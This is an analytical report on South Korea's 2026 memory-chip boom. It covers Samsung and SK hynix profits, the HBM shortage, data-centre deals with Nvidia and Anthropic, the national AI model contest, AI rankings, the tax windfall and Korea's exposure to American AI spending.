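Pay is a problem at Samsung. Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of 26 Trillion Won Semiconductor Support Plan* carries a headline about a labor-management agreement that postponed a general strike and deferred for a year an allocation involving loss-making units. The foundry is probably one of those units. Record profits in memory make it harder to settle how much workers there and in weaker divisions should receive, and because of the deferral, Samsung will face the question again while it is trying to staff new lines.

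### What the government has done so far

The government's main promise is to cut the time needed to develop an industrial site, previously more than ten years, by over half. At Yongin it plans to put transmission lines underground, which should reduce local opposition.

The clearest result is at Onyang, where Samsung broke ground on its HBM packaging plant on 12 November. The plant should open in June 2028, a year earlier than first planned, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan*. President Lee said there that the province and city had cut the time for permits to about a third, according to 박 (2026), in *이재용 "온양, 최첨단 HBM 거점으로"…공장 가동 1년 앞당긴다*. 전자신문 reports that the time was cut by only one third. Samsung has assembled and tested chips at its Onyang campus for 35 years, so a packaging plant there is much easier to deliver than a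 new factory complex in the southwest.

The authorities also relaxed limits on how much floor space SK hynix could build on its land in Yongin, and the company raised its budget for Y1 to 31 trillion won and moved the first cleanroom from May to February 2027 (Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In*). The looser limits only partly explain these changes, because SK hynix was also responding to strong demand.

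A smaller project, the "Trinity Fab", is meant to reduce dependence on foreign equipment. It is a test line inside Y1 where Korean suppliers can try out materials and machines under factory conditions. National and local government are paying 431 billion won towards it, and SK hynix is providing a cleanroom and staff worth about the same amount. Testing should start in late 2027, too late to help equip the first part of Y1.

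### How long the shortage will last

Samsung said in October that memory would still be in short supply in 2028, citing several market researchers. SK hynix said the same of 2030. Its managers argued that "more investment, more fabs" does not mean more supply, partly because shrinking circuits now adds fewer bits per wafer than it used to.

Song reports that the market research firm Omdia expects demand for DRAM to grow by 19% a year from 2025 to 2030, to about 2.4 times its starting level. SK Group plans to double SK hynix's capacity in five years. If each wafer also yielded about 4% more bits every year, SK hynix's output would keep pace with that forecast, but it would not make up the existing shortage.

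Investors are more worried about a glut. Ansari and Kyal attribute the fall in SK hynix's shares after its July results partly to fears that higher spending would lead to oversupply. Analysts then lowered their average forecast for third-quarter revenue to 102.9 trillion won. SK hynix reported slightly more, 104.6 trillion, but one quarter's result is little help in predicting 2029.

When the shortage ends depends heavily on how large it is now. Suppose demand grows by 19% a year, as Omdia expects, and supply by 25%, close to SK hynix's forecast for the DRAM market in 2027. If customers want 10% more memory than the industry can make, supply catches up in about two years, in late 2028. If they want 20% more, it takes nearly four years, until the middle of 2030. If they want twice what the industry can make, it takes 14 years.

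SK hynix has said that customers want more than twice what it can supply. That ratio is hard to apply to the whole market, because the company expects the shortage to end much sooner than a gap that large would suggest. The company was also answering a question about HBM, and some of the requests may be inflated or duplicated.

Both chipmakers gain when people expect a long shortage. Buyers who think memory will be scarce until 2030 are more willing to sign five-year contracts, and shareholders are more willing to accept heavy spending. SK hynix's later date suits its contracts particularly well, as most run into the early 2030s. The government also benefits, because a shortage that ended in 2028 would weaken the case for four more factories in the southwest. Buyers would rather believe the shortage will end early, which would give them a reason to wait or ask for shorter contracts.

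Forecasting scarcity is a risk for the chipmakers because it encourages Micron and Chinese companies to expand. But Samsung and SK hynix also help decide how long the shortage lasts. By 2029 they should have several large buildings ready for machines, and they have told investors that they will install those machines only as fast as demand justifies.

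## What Korea gains for its own AI: data centres, models and rank

SK hynix makes most of its sales through its American subsidiaries, so most of its memory probably serves American companies' AI. Those sales could still help Korea build its own AI, by paying for accelerators or by making Nvidia more willing to supply them. In 2026 that help was much easier to see in plans for data centres than in Korean models, whose developers had little computing power by American standards.

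### Selling memory to Nvidia and buying it back

SK Telecom's planned 2-gigawatt data centre is the most direct link between Korean memory and Korean computing. In June 2026 SK Telecom joined Nvidia's programme for cloud companies that rent out computing power on Nvidia systems, according to *SK텔레콤·엔비디아, AI 팩토리 내년 가동* (장, 2026). The company will start with Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, and add Vera Rubin systems later, according to *SK 电讯将基于 NVIDIA DSX 平台建设 GW 级 AI 工厂云，2027 年投运* (钟, 2026). Nvidia gave 2027 as the start date for the first "AI factory" only, not for the full 2 gigawatts.

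SK hynix sells memory to Nvidia, and SK Telecom will buy some of it back inside Nvidia's systems. A rough calculation shows how much money would flow each way. Nvidia estimates that a 200-megawatt site holds about 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, so 2 gigawatts would hold about a million. Each GPU has 288 GB of HBM4 if it carries eight 12-layer stacks. If two GPUs share a CPU with 1.5 TB of ordinary DRAM, each GPU's share is about 750 GB. At an assumed $10 a gigabyte, the memory costs $10,380 per GPU. The table's $50,000 price for a finished system is also an assumption.

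| | Per GPU | For 2 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom pays Nvidia | $50,000 | $50 billion |
| Nvidia pays SK hynix, if it supplies all the memory | $10,380 | $10.4 billion |
| Net payment from Korea | $39,620 | $39.6 billion |

To bring the difference back into the country, SK hynix would have to sell Nvidia the memory for another 3.8 million GPUs installed elsewhere. At 2026 prices it could do that quickly, since its third-quarter revenue alone was about $79 billion. But that money belongs to SK hynix, which has different shareholders from SK Telecom. SK Telecom has to pay for its systems from its own funds, loans or outside investors. Nam and Lee report that its agreement with Nvidia includes "investment cooperation".

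SK hynix's memory probably helped SK Telecom get priority access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. SK Telecom obtained that access in July, while SK hynix was promising Nvidia a stable supply of memory, and Nvidia has every reason to stay on good terms with SK Group during a shortage. But Korean companies that make no memory have also made plans to get Nvidia's chips. Nvidia agreed to supply Naver and even to invest $1 billion in it, and Hyundai plans to use 50,000 Blackwell GPUs for robots and cars. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to look for other customers, because several of the big American cloud companies now design their own chips.

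### Who pays for the data centres and who will use them

The government announced roughly 5 gigawatts at the San Francisco summit, equivalent to 2 million B200 GPUs. SK Telecom accounts for 2 gigawatts of that, and most of the other projects also depend on foreign money, foreign customers or both.

| Project | Size | Who pays | Likely users | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
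| SK Telecom and Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | SK Telecom, possibly with outside investors | Companies in Korea and the rest of Asia | First part due in 2027 |
| SK Telecom and AWS, Ulsan | Expansion to about 1 GW planned | Split not published | AWS's customers | Under construction |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | 1 GW | Not published | Anthropic | Preliminary agreement |
| Naver, Sejong | 200 MW by 2028, later 1 GW | Naver, Brookfield, Nvidia | Korean and American AI companies | Expansion announced |
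| State frontier AI project | 10,000 GPUs | Government, with matching private money | Selected Korean developers | Due to begin in March 2027 |

The Ulsan site is the furthest along of SK Telecom's projects. It should open in the second half of 2027, according to *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026), so none of SK Telecom's large new sites will add to Korea's computing power by the end of 2026. Chey Tae-won said in September that talks with global technology companies about expanding the Ulsan site were moving quickly.

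SK Telecom's longer-term plans are much bigger. *SK Telecom Pursues 15GW AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a company release from early July, set a goal of up to 15 gigawatts, with the first 5 starting up in stages from 2029. Those 5 may overlap with the 5 gigawatts that the government announced three weeks later. The company is still arranging basic equipment. Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres* describes an agreement to secure parts for the 345-kilovolt substations that sites of this size need.

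Naver's financing is better documented than SK Telecom's. In June, Naver announced a 55-megawatt installation of Nvidia systems at its existing data centre in the city of Sejong. NVIDIA (2026) describes a plan to expand this to 200 megawatts by 2028. Nvidia will invest its $1 billion only once Naver has secured at least $9 billion of committed financing from other sources. If Brookfield provided less than its non-binding maximum, Naver would have to find the rest before it received Nvidia's money. Naver would then spend much of that money on Nvidia's GPUs.

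Korean companies will probably own most of these machines. Ownership brings rental income but doesn't reserve any computing power for Korean AI. Nvidia's announcement describes SK Telecom's site as serving "global compute demand", so a Korean start-up that wants time on it may have to outbid customers from across the region. Anthropic would presumably use its gigawatt to run Claude. Korea would still gain some influence over foreign companies whose equipment is on its territory, and Korean users might get faster service.

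Even Korea's 5 gigawatts is small compared with what American developers have arranged. Anthropic alone had agreed to twice that much with Amazon, Google and Broadcom by May, and a fifth of Korea's capacity is meant for Anthropic.

The state is also a buyer, but its AI model competition has used only a small part of the 50,000 or more GPUs planned for its programme. The competing teams had support amounting to about 768 B200 GPUs in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

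Public spending is rising quickly. President Lee's 2027 budget proposed 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for AI, chips and data centres, nearly twice the 2026 amount, according to Stan's *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'* (2026). The Public Growth Fund combines state and private money. By the end of November it had given AI-related companies more than 8 trillion won in investment and other financial support, and it plans to provide over 10 trillion more in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The total would pay for many GPUs, but "AI-related" is a broad label, so some of the money may go to other things.

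### The competition for a national model

In June 2025 the science ministry launched a contest to develop Korean foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies can adapt to their own needs. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate some in each round.

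The first round, in January 2026, hurt the contest's reputation. The ministry cut Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI business of the game company NCSoft, then changed its rules to admit an extra team, the start-up Motif Technologies. In August the ministry cut Motif too, although its model had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The scores are from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

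| Team | Model | Index score, August 2026 | Result of second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for tests by users. Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about 4 points because the index counted for only 25 of the benchmark points. Motif's 47 out of 100 became 11.75 out of 25, and LG's 31 became 7.75. In the user tests, the best and worst teams were 5 points apart, as 안 (2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*. A team that did badly with users could lose more than the 4 points it had gained from a 16-point lead on the index.

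Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had outstanding technology but scored lower on usability. The ministry also said the teams had agreed to the criteria. Those criteria make sense for choosing a model that Korean offices and factories will use. SK Telecom already runs its models in large commercial services, and Upstage has built its model into the web portal Daum and works with the Korean chip company FuriosaAI. But if the aim is to catch up with the world's best models, it is odd to withdraw support from the team that was closest.

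The ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and that no model from outside the United States and China scored higher. Its score of 47 would meet the 95% target only if the best model in the world scored no more than 49.5, which would put every model ahead of Motif within 2.5 points of it. The remaining teams are further back. Upstage's 37 would meet the target only if the leader scored 39 or less, and Motif's score is higher than that.

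The gap with the global technology companies is partly one of model size. SK Telecom increased its model from 519 billion weights to 688 billion between the first two rounds, and LG also made its model much larger. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said small models would not be enough to close the gap (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). He described LG's slower progress in the second round as a necessary step towards a larger model. Larger models need more accelerators to train, and a contest that divides a small supply among several teams is a poor way of providing them.

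Naver is basing its HyperCLOVA X models on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, and adding its own data and training. This should save Naver a lot of money, but it also means that Korea's largest internet company will depend on Nvidia for both its accelerators and the starting point of its models. The ministry, by contrast, had put more emphasis on models' independence after the first round.

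### A second programme for frontier models

By autumn the government had concluded that the contest could not meet its original aim. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, asked in August whether a system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changed every three to six months. Officials said global competition had changed after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April. In October the ministry announced a separate project for frontier AI, or models that match the world's best, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money.

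Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would go towards 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won towards training data. The state would invest in a company, perhaps one set up for the purpose by Korea's leading model developers, and receive a share of any returns. Participating companies would have to match the public money. Full matching would bring the project's funding to 9.4 trillion won, or about $7 billion, which is less than a ninth of what Anthropic raised in a single funding round in May.

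Korea's strength in memory does little to reduce the project's cost. The GPU budget is 390 million won (about $290,000) per GPU, which presumably covers servers, networks and several years of operation as well as the chips. At the prices assumed earlier, the memory for all 10,000 GPUs would cost about $104 million, so the government would save less than 4% of the GPU budget even if Samsung and SK hynix supplied it for free.

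President Lee told parliament in November that he wanted a Korean model to reach world-leading performance and called it a national strategic asset. His officials have described a lower target. According to Nam, the project is meant to compete with leading Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt. That would still be a large improvement and might be more useful to Korea than a failed attempt to match the best American models.

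The original contest continues alongside the new project. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027 and begin the frontier project in March, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. It intended to invite applications for the frontier project as soon as parliament passed the budget, 이 (2026) reported in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. Parliament passed an amended version of the government's proposal on 2 December, according to Oh (2026) in *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*. The finalists can join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries.

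Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that both programmes are needed. He argues that once a frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will use it instead of the national foundation model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University objects that the contest was meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Choi wants the government to define the goal and the time needed before spending the money.

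Bae replies that the two programmes serve different needs. The contest should spread AI through industry and public services, while the frontier project should deal with cybersecurity threats and scientific problems that weaker models cannot solve. His distinction is reasonable, since a factory may prefer a cheap model suited to its machines to a more capable general one. But Lee Seong-yeob's argument applies to foreign models too. If Korean companies choose the most capable model they can buy, many will choose an American one long before Korea has a frontier model to offer.

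### Samsung employees and Claude

Samsung's affiliates have already made that choice, at least in part. Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, reportedly provides Anthropic's Claude to about 70,000 employees at 20 affiliates. At the summit it signed its first strategic partnership with Anthropic. The two companies will look for business customers in Korea together, run trial projects for them and train engineers to install and maintain Claude. Samsung SDS hopes to use what it has learned inside the group to sell AI services to other companies.

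Korea thus supplies part of the hardware behind Claude and pays to use the finished product. At an assumed $50 a month per user, 70,000 subscriptions would cost $42 million a year. SK hynix takes in that much revenue in a little over an hour. American AI services would have to become far more expensive or widely used to cost Korea nearly as much as it earns from memory. The greater risk is that Korea depends on Anthropic's decisions about prices, features and who may use its best models.

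Korea rose from 25th place in AI adoption in the first half of 2025 to 18th in the second, according to *AI Index 2026*, Stanford University's yearly survey of AI. Digital Today reported that Korea's gain of 4.8 percentage points was the largest of any country. Such adoption figures include the use of foreign models, so people using Claude or ChatGPT raise Korea's rank as much as people using a Korean model.

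Korea also has many of the machines that "physical AI" would control. In the year covered by the index, it installed 30,600 industrial robots, the fourth-largest number in the world after China (295,000), Japan (44,500) and the United States (34,200). Korea installed almost as many as the United States, whose economy is many times larger. These figures support the government's plan to make the country a test bed for AI in factories, though they don't show how many of the robots use AI.

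### Where Korea ranks

Korean officials have begun to speak as if the country were already third. In August, Ryu said the latest models strengthened Korea's position as one of the world's three leading AI powers. A week later, Artificial Analysis called Korea a clear third behind the United States and China (Kim, 2026). Bae welcomed this but warned that Korea had "a long way to go" before it could be satisfied with third place (Money Today, 2026).

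The answer depends on the index, and so does the size of the gap.

| Index | What it counts | United States and China | Korea | Closest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, August 2026 | Test scores of each country's best models | First and second | Third, with 47 | No other country above 47 |
| Stanford AI Index 2026 | Notable models released in 2025 | 50 and 30 | Third, with 5 | Canada, France and the UK, 1 each |
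| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2024 data | 42 indicators, including research, economy, infrastructure and policy | 78.60 and 36.95 | Fourth, with 17.24 | India 21.59, UK 16.64 |

Korea ranks highest in indexes that cover only models. Stanford has since agreed to raise its count of notable Korean models from five to eight, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. Five of the eight came out of the government's contest, and LG AI Research made four of them. Without the contest's models, Korea would have had three, still more than any country except the United States and China. Third place on this measure is therefore fairly safe, but eight models are only about a quarter of China's total and a sixth of America's.

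The Vibrancy Tool measures much more than models. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports that India overtook several countries to rank third on 2024 data. Korea was 4.35 points behind India and only 0.60 ahead of the UK, so a small change in method or data could move it up or down a place. It trailed China by almost 20 points and the United States by more than 61.

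Those figures also predate the contest for a national model and most of the memory boom. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said they would be updated by the end of the year, and Korea could well overtake India in that update. But the report also found that private investment in Korean AI was low compared with leading countries and that more AI specialists left Korea than arrived. Both would hold Korea back in a broad ranking.

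A government can also perform quite differently from its country's AI companies. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI. Asia Business Daily reported that Korea fell from third to eighth out of 195 countries in the 2025 index, scoring well on policy but less well on infrastructure.

None of these rankings gives Korea much credit for HBM. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* explains that users of the Vibrancy Tool can change the weight of each indicator. To show how credit for HBM might affect the ranking, the table combines the tool's published results with a hypothetical chip score based on each country's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Korea, with about 83% of that revenue, would score 100. The United States would score 22 because of Micron, and China and India would score zero.

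| Weight of the chip score | United States | China | India | Korea | Korea's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 | 37.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | Fourth |
| 5% | 75.8 | 35.1 | 20.5 | 21.4 | Third |
| 20% | 67.2 | 29.6 | 17.3 | 33.8 | Second |
| 50% | 50.2 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 58.6 | First |

Korea passes India if memory has a weight of just over 4%, China at about 17% and the United States at 44%. Anyone who thinks memory is a substantial part of AI power can therefore easily justify ranking Korea third.

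The choice of which chip to count matters as much as the weight it gets. If the extra score measured sales of AI accelerators instead of HBM, the United States would get nearly all the points because of Nvidia, and Korea would get almost none. An accelerator needs both HBM and a processor, and there is no neutral way to decide how much of an AI system's value comes from each. A ranking that counts HBM heavily mostly rewards Korea for its undisputed strength as a supplier.

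### Supplier or AI power

Chey Tae-won has made the most direct case that memory can help Korea develop its own AI. When SK Group announced its partnership with Nvidia, he said that SK hynix's memory and SK Telecom's infrastructure would help Korea go from being a leading user of AI to being a global centre for it. He argued that competitiveness depends on "how much intelligence we can produce" as well as how well people use it. On this view, chips bring in Nvidia, Nvidia's systems bring in customers such as Anthropic, and Korean companies learn to build and run AI on a large scale.

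American companies have made similar arguments. OpenAI's *South Korea Economic Blueprint* (2025) presented Samsung and SK's part in the Stargate project as a way to expand AI infrastructure in Korea as well as abroad. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said Korea had "all the ingredients to become a global AI powerhouse". Both companies were customers for Korean memory, and Nvidia also wanted to sell its systems to Korea.

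Some of the data centres planned for Korea would probably have come even if the country made no HBM. India makes none, but in late 2025 Amazon promised to invest $35 billion there by 2030 and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion, Outlook Business reports. Amazon's figure includes logistics, so not all of it is for AI. Still, American companies evidently invest in countries that offer them customers, land and power, whether or not those countries sell them memory.

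Korea's memory chips give it leverage that India lacks, because American AI companies cannot easily do without them. If Anthropic or OpenAI restricted Korean access to their best models, Korea could in principle respond by limiting exports of HBM. Sung-han Kim's idea of Korea as the "body" of American AI depends on this mutual need. But SK hynix and Samsung hold the contracts, not the government, and a threat to break them would damage the reputation for reliability that President Lee was promoting in San Francisco.

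Korea's own models are the weakest part of its case for being an AI power. The government's contest supports its teams with about 1,000 GPUs, or 0.05% of the 2 million announced at the summit. The frontier project would have 10,000 newer GPUs, about 1% of what SK Telecom's Nvidia site could hold. Korea could multiply the computing power available to its own developers by renting them a small part of the planned data centres. No agreement announced so far requires this, and foreign customers may be able to pay more.

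The government can change this more easily than it can change Nvidia's chip designs. It could, for example, offer faster permits to operators that reserve part of each new site for Korean developers, or pay for the developers' machine time. This would make the sites less profitable for SK Telecom and Naver, and it would help only if the developers had the people and data to use the extra computing power well.

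Timing limits how much Korea's memory supply can help it get accelerators. Priority access is most valuable while accelerators are scarce, and Nvidia has most reason to grant it while HBM is scarce. Samsung expects the memory shortage to last through 2028 and SK hynix expects it to last through 2030, but SK Telecom's first 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity will start up only in stages from 2029. If the shortage ends in 2028, SK Telecom will be placing its largest orders for Nvidia systems just as Nvidia no longer needs to give SK Group priority.

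## What the chip boom does to Korea's economy and its exposure to US buyers

Samsung Electronics made an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of 107.4 trillion won, or about $80 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 85 trillion won for Nvidia in its latest reported quarter, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다[종합]*. Chips brought in about 99% of Samsung's profit. SK hynix earned 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%.

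These profits now support Korea's stock market, its tax revenue and much of its public spending on AI. They come mostly from high chip prices, which depend largely on American spending on data centres.

### How much of the growth came from price

Samsung's memory prices in the first nine months of 2026 were about 3.7 times their 2025 average, according to 박, citing the company's quarterly filing. Memory revenue was 336.3 trillion won in those nine months, compared with 104.1 trillion in all of 2025. Average monthly revenue was therefore 4.3 times as high, which means the quantity sold per month grew by only about 16%.

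At 2025 prices, the same chips would have brought in about 91 trillion won, or 245 trillion less. That difference is nearly as much as Samsung's entire operating profit for the nine months, which was 254 trillion. Samsung had little room to sell more chips, because its memory lines were already running 100% of the available time.

SK hynix's latest quarter was less lopsided. Brokers estimate that its DRAM prices rose by a little under 30% from the second quarter to the third and its shipments by about 10% (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 4분기 영업이익 100兆↑…줄지어 전망 상향*). Together these imply that DRAM revenue grew by about 41%, close to TrendForce's figure of 43% in dollars. SK hynix's total revenue grew by 32% in won. A stronger won reduced the value of its dollar sales, and the broker Yuanta estimated that this lowered profit by 5 to 6 trillion won.

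Quantity may matter more in the fourth quarter. SK hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM, while Hana Securities expects the company's DRAM prices to rise by 10%. TrendForce also forecasts smaller price increases across the market. Long-term contracts cap prices on about half of all purchases, and makers of PCs and phones can hardly afford to pay more, as 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

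Samsung's division for phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter on revenue of 52.1 trillion, its second loss in a row. 정 (2026), in *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'*, attributes the loss to the cost of memory, other materials and shipping. 박 reports that Samsung plans to concentrate on its most expensive phones in 2027 and expects the market for cheap ones to shrink. Korean companies that buy memory but have no chip division to offset the cost are in a worse position.

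### Where the profits go

Shareholders will receive more of the money than new factories will.

| Trillion won | SK hynix | Samsung Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, January–September 2026 | 181.5 | 254.2 |
| Planned return to shareholders for 2026 | About 100 | 90–110 |
| Planned capital spending in 2026 | 45–50 | 84.4 |

SK hynix plans to pay at least 30 trillion won in dividends and spend more than 60 trillion won buying back and cancelling its own shares, Nam reports. Samsung had committed 35 trillion won of its total by the end of October, including a 30 trillion won dividend, according to 박 and 박 (2026), in *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판..10개사와 메모리 LTA 협상"(종합)*. Together, the two companies plan to return about one and a half times as much to shareholders as they invest. Foreign investors owned roughly half of both companies in 2025. If they still do, about half of the dividends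 will leave Korea.

SK hynix is also saving. At the end of September it held 114.5 trillion won in cash, or 98.7 trillion after subtracting debt, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). The cash would help it keep building through a short slump.

Employees receive a smaller share, but it is divided among few people. In 2025, SK hynix agreed with its unions to pay out 10% of annual operating profit as bonuses. Profit from the first nine months of 2026 alone would add about 18 trillion won to the bonus pool, or more than 500 million won (about $400,000) for each of its roughly 34,000 employees. These employees make up about 0.1% of Korea's workforce, so the bonuses do little directly for most households.

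### The tax windfall

Most Koreans share in the boom mainly through the state. In September, the finance ministry raised its forecast of 2026 tax revenue by 63.2 trillion won, and corporate tax made up more than half of the increase.

| Trillion won | 2025 | 2026, September forecast | 2027 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| National tax revenue | 373.9 | 478.6 | 584.4 |
| Corporate tax | About 85 | 136.3 | 216.7 |
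| Corporate tax as a share | 22.6% | 28.5% | 37.1% |

Corporate tax made up only 18.6% of total tax revenue in 2024, after the last memory slump, according to *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'* (임, 2026). Based on the budget's figures, corporate tax accounts for about 63% of the growth in tax revenue from 2025 to 2027.

Taxes other than corporate tax also depend on chips. From January to July 2026, national tax revenue was 41.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier, but corporate tax contributed only 4.4 trillion won of the increase because the chipmakers' half-year payments were not due until August and September. 이 (2026) reports in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* that bonuses and property sales raised income tax, heavy share trading raised the taxes on trading, and higher consumption and imports raised value-added tax. A fall in memory prices would reduce bonuses and share trading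 as well as profits.

The ministry has struggled to predict this revenue. The finance minister told parliament in October that his officials had used an AI model for their March forecast and had underestimated the speed of the chip boom. In the three previous years, officials had overestimated revenue, which fell short of the original budgets by a total of 95.7 trillion won.

### The dispute over the Future Fund

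The government is putting much of the windfall into a new Future Fund, which will start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won. About 158.5 trillion of this is "windfall revenue", meaning expected tax revenue above its long-term trend, and another 39.2 trillion is 2026 revenue above the official forecast, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

The government's original plan, for a fund of 162.3 trillion won, divided the money like this:

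| Use in 2027 | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Projects | 45.4 |
| Reducing new government borrowing | 12.5 |
| Reserve for later years | 104.4 |

The fund's projects cover young people, the regions and education as well as AI. More than 7 trillion won goes to cash and similar support, such as a child allowance and a basic income for rural areas, and this is 1.6 trillion won more than AI gets (임 and 이, 2026, *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*). AI's share is therefore roughly 5.5 trillion won, or 12% of the project money. The whole 2027 budget includes 21.3 trillion won for chips, data centres and robots.

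The conservative People Power Party, the main opposition, wanted to use the extra revenue to repay government debt. It also objected that the fund would be partly outside parliament's control and would harm local governments' finances, as Financial News reported in August. The two main parties compromised on 2 December. The fund will go ahead, but the government may change its spending by only up to 20%, rather than 30%, without parliament's approval, and it may use surplus money to redeem bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

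The opposition's case is stronger for some parts of the fund than for others. A reserve is a reasonable use of temporary income. Its effect is similar to that of repaying debt, since a government that has repaid debt can borrow again in a slump. A child allowance is harder to justify, because families will expect it to continue after memory prices have fallen. The fund's projects may also have been approved too easily. Ministries received at least what they had asked for on 125 of the 131 spending projects, 이 reports.

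The government also calculates the windfall from taxes it expects but has not yet collected. If memory prices fell during 2027, the fund could have promised money that never arrived. Defenders reply that the fund is meant to save in good years and spend in bad ones. That works only if the good years last long enough to fill it, and 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, already raises the possibility that the extra revenue will stop in 2029 and public debt will rise.

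### How much of the economy depends on chips

Korea already depended heavily on chips before prices rose sharply. According to the trade ministry, chip exports reached $173.4 billion in 2025, or 24% of Korea's total exports of $709.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Samsung and SK hynix took in $128 billion from DRAM, equal to about three quarters of Korea's 2025 chip exports.

Chips probably made up well over a third of Korea's exports by then. DRAM would account for 43% of combined DRAM and non-chip exports if four fifths of that DRAM revenue counted as Korean exports and non-chip exports stayed at their 2025 average of $134 billion a quarter. The four-fifths share is an assumption that allows for the chips SK hynix makes in China and the few that stay in Korea.

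The two companies' chip profits came to 190 trillion won in the third quarter, equal to about 30% of South Korea's average quarterly economic output in 2024. According to the Bank of Korea, output that year was about 2,560 trillion won, or 640 trillion a quarter.

The boom has a much smaller effect on real growth, because statisticians measure it at constant prices. If Samsung sells 16% more memory at 3.7 times the price, only the 16% counts as extra production. This helps explain why tax revenue can rise by more than a quarter in a year while shops and small manufacturers notice little change. At the start of 2026, Rhee Chang-yong, then governor of the Bank of Korea, warned of this divide. The bank expected growth of 1.8% that year, but only 1.4% without the IT industries.

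The stock market depends on the same two companies. On 28 October SK hynix's shares closed up 10.9%, and Samsung's rose about 9% during the day, according to 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 곽노정이 직접 답하자 주가 11%↑…삼성전자에 쏠린 눈*. The KOSPI, Korea's main share index, gained more than 6%, 董 reports. If both companies had gained 10%, they would have had to make up 60% of the index to produce that result with no other share moving, or 50% with all the others up 2%. Korean savers who own a fund that follows the index therefore have about half of that investment in two memory chip makers.

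American buyers provide most of the demand. SK hynix's American sales subsidiaries brought in 69% of its revenue in 2025. Samsung's customers are more varied because it sells phones and televisions worldwide, and its five largest account for only about 24% of sales. But two of those five, Alphabet and Amazon, buy server memory for much the same reason as Microsoft and Meta. Having several large American customers therefore protects Samsung against trouble at one of them, but offers little protection against a general cut in AI spending.

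### What a fall in American AI spending would do

American companies could cause a slump just by holding their spending flat. SK hynix expects cloud companies worldwide to increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, and DRAM sales across the industry to grow by about 25% in volume. If the industry made 25% more DRAM but American companies' spending stayed flat, and demand for memory stayed flat with it, a fifth of the output would have no buyer at the old price. Customers with full warehouses would also stop ordering until they had used up their stock, as they did in 2022.

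Prices would then fall. The table shows what would happen to the two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 if prices halved, or if they fell by two thirds, as Micron's chief executive recalled one chip's price doing in the last crash. It assumes that the companies sell the same quantity at the same cost, that flash prices fall as far as DRAM prices, and that the tax rate is 20%.

| Trillion won | Third quarter of 2026 | Prices halve | Prices fall by two thirds |
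|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, quarterly profit | 83.3 | 31.0 | 13.6 |
| Samsung's chip division, quarterly profit | 106.5 | 36.2 | 12.7 |
| Both companies, profit at an annual rate | 759 | 269 | 105 |
| Corporate tax at 20% | 152 | 54 | 21 |
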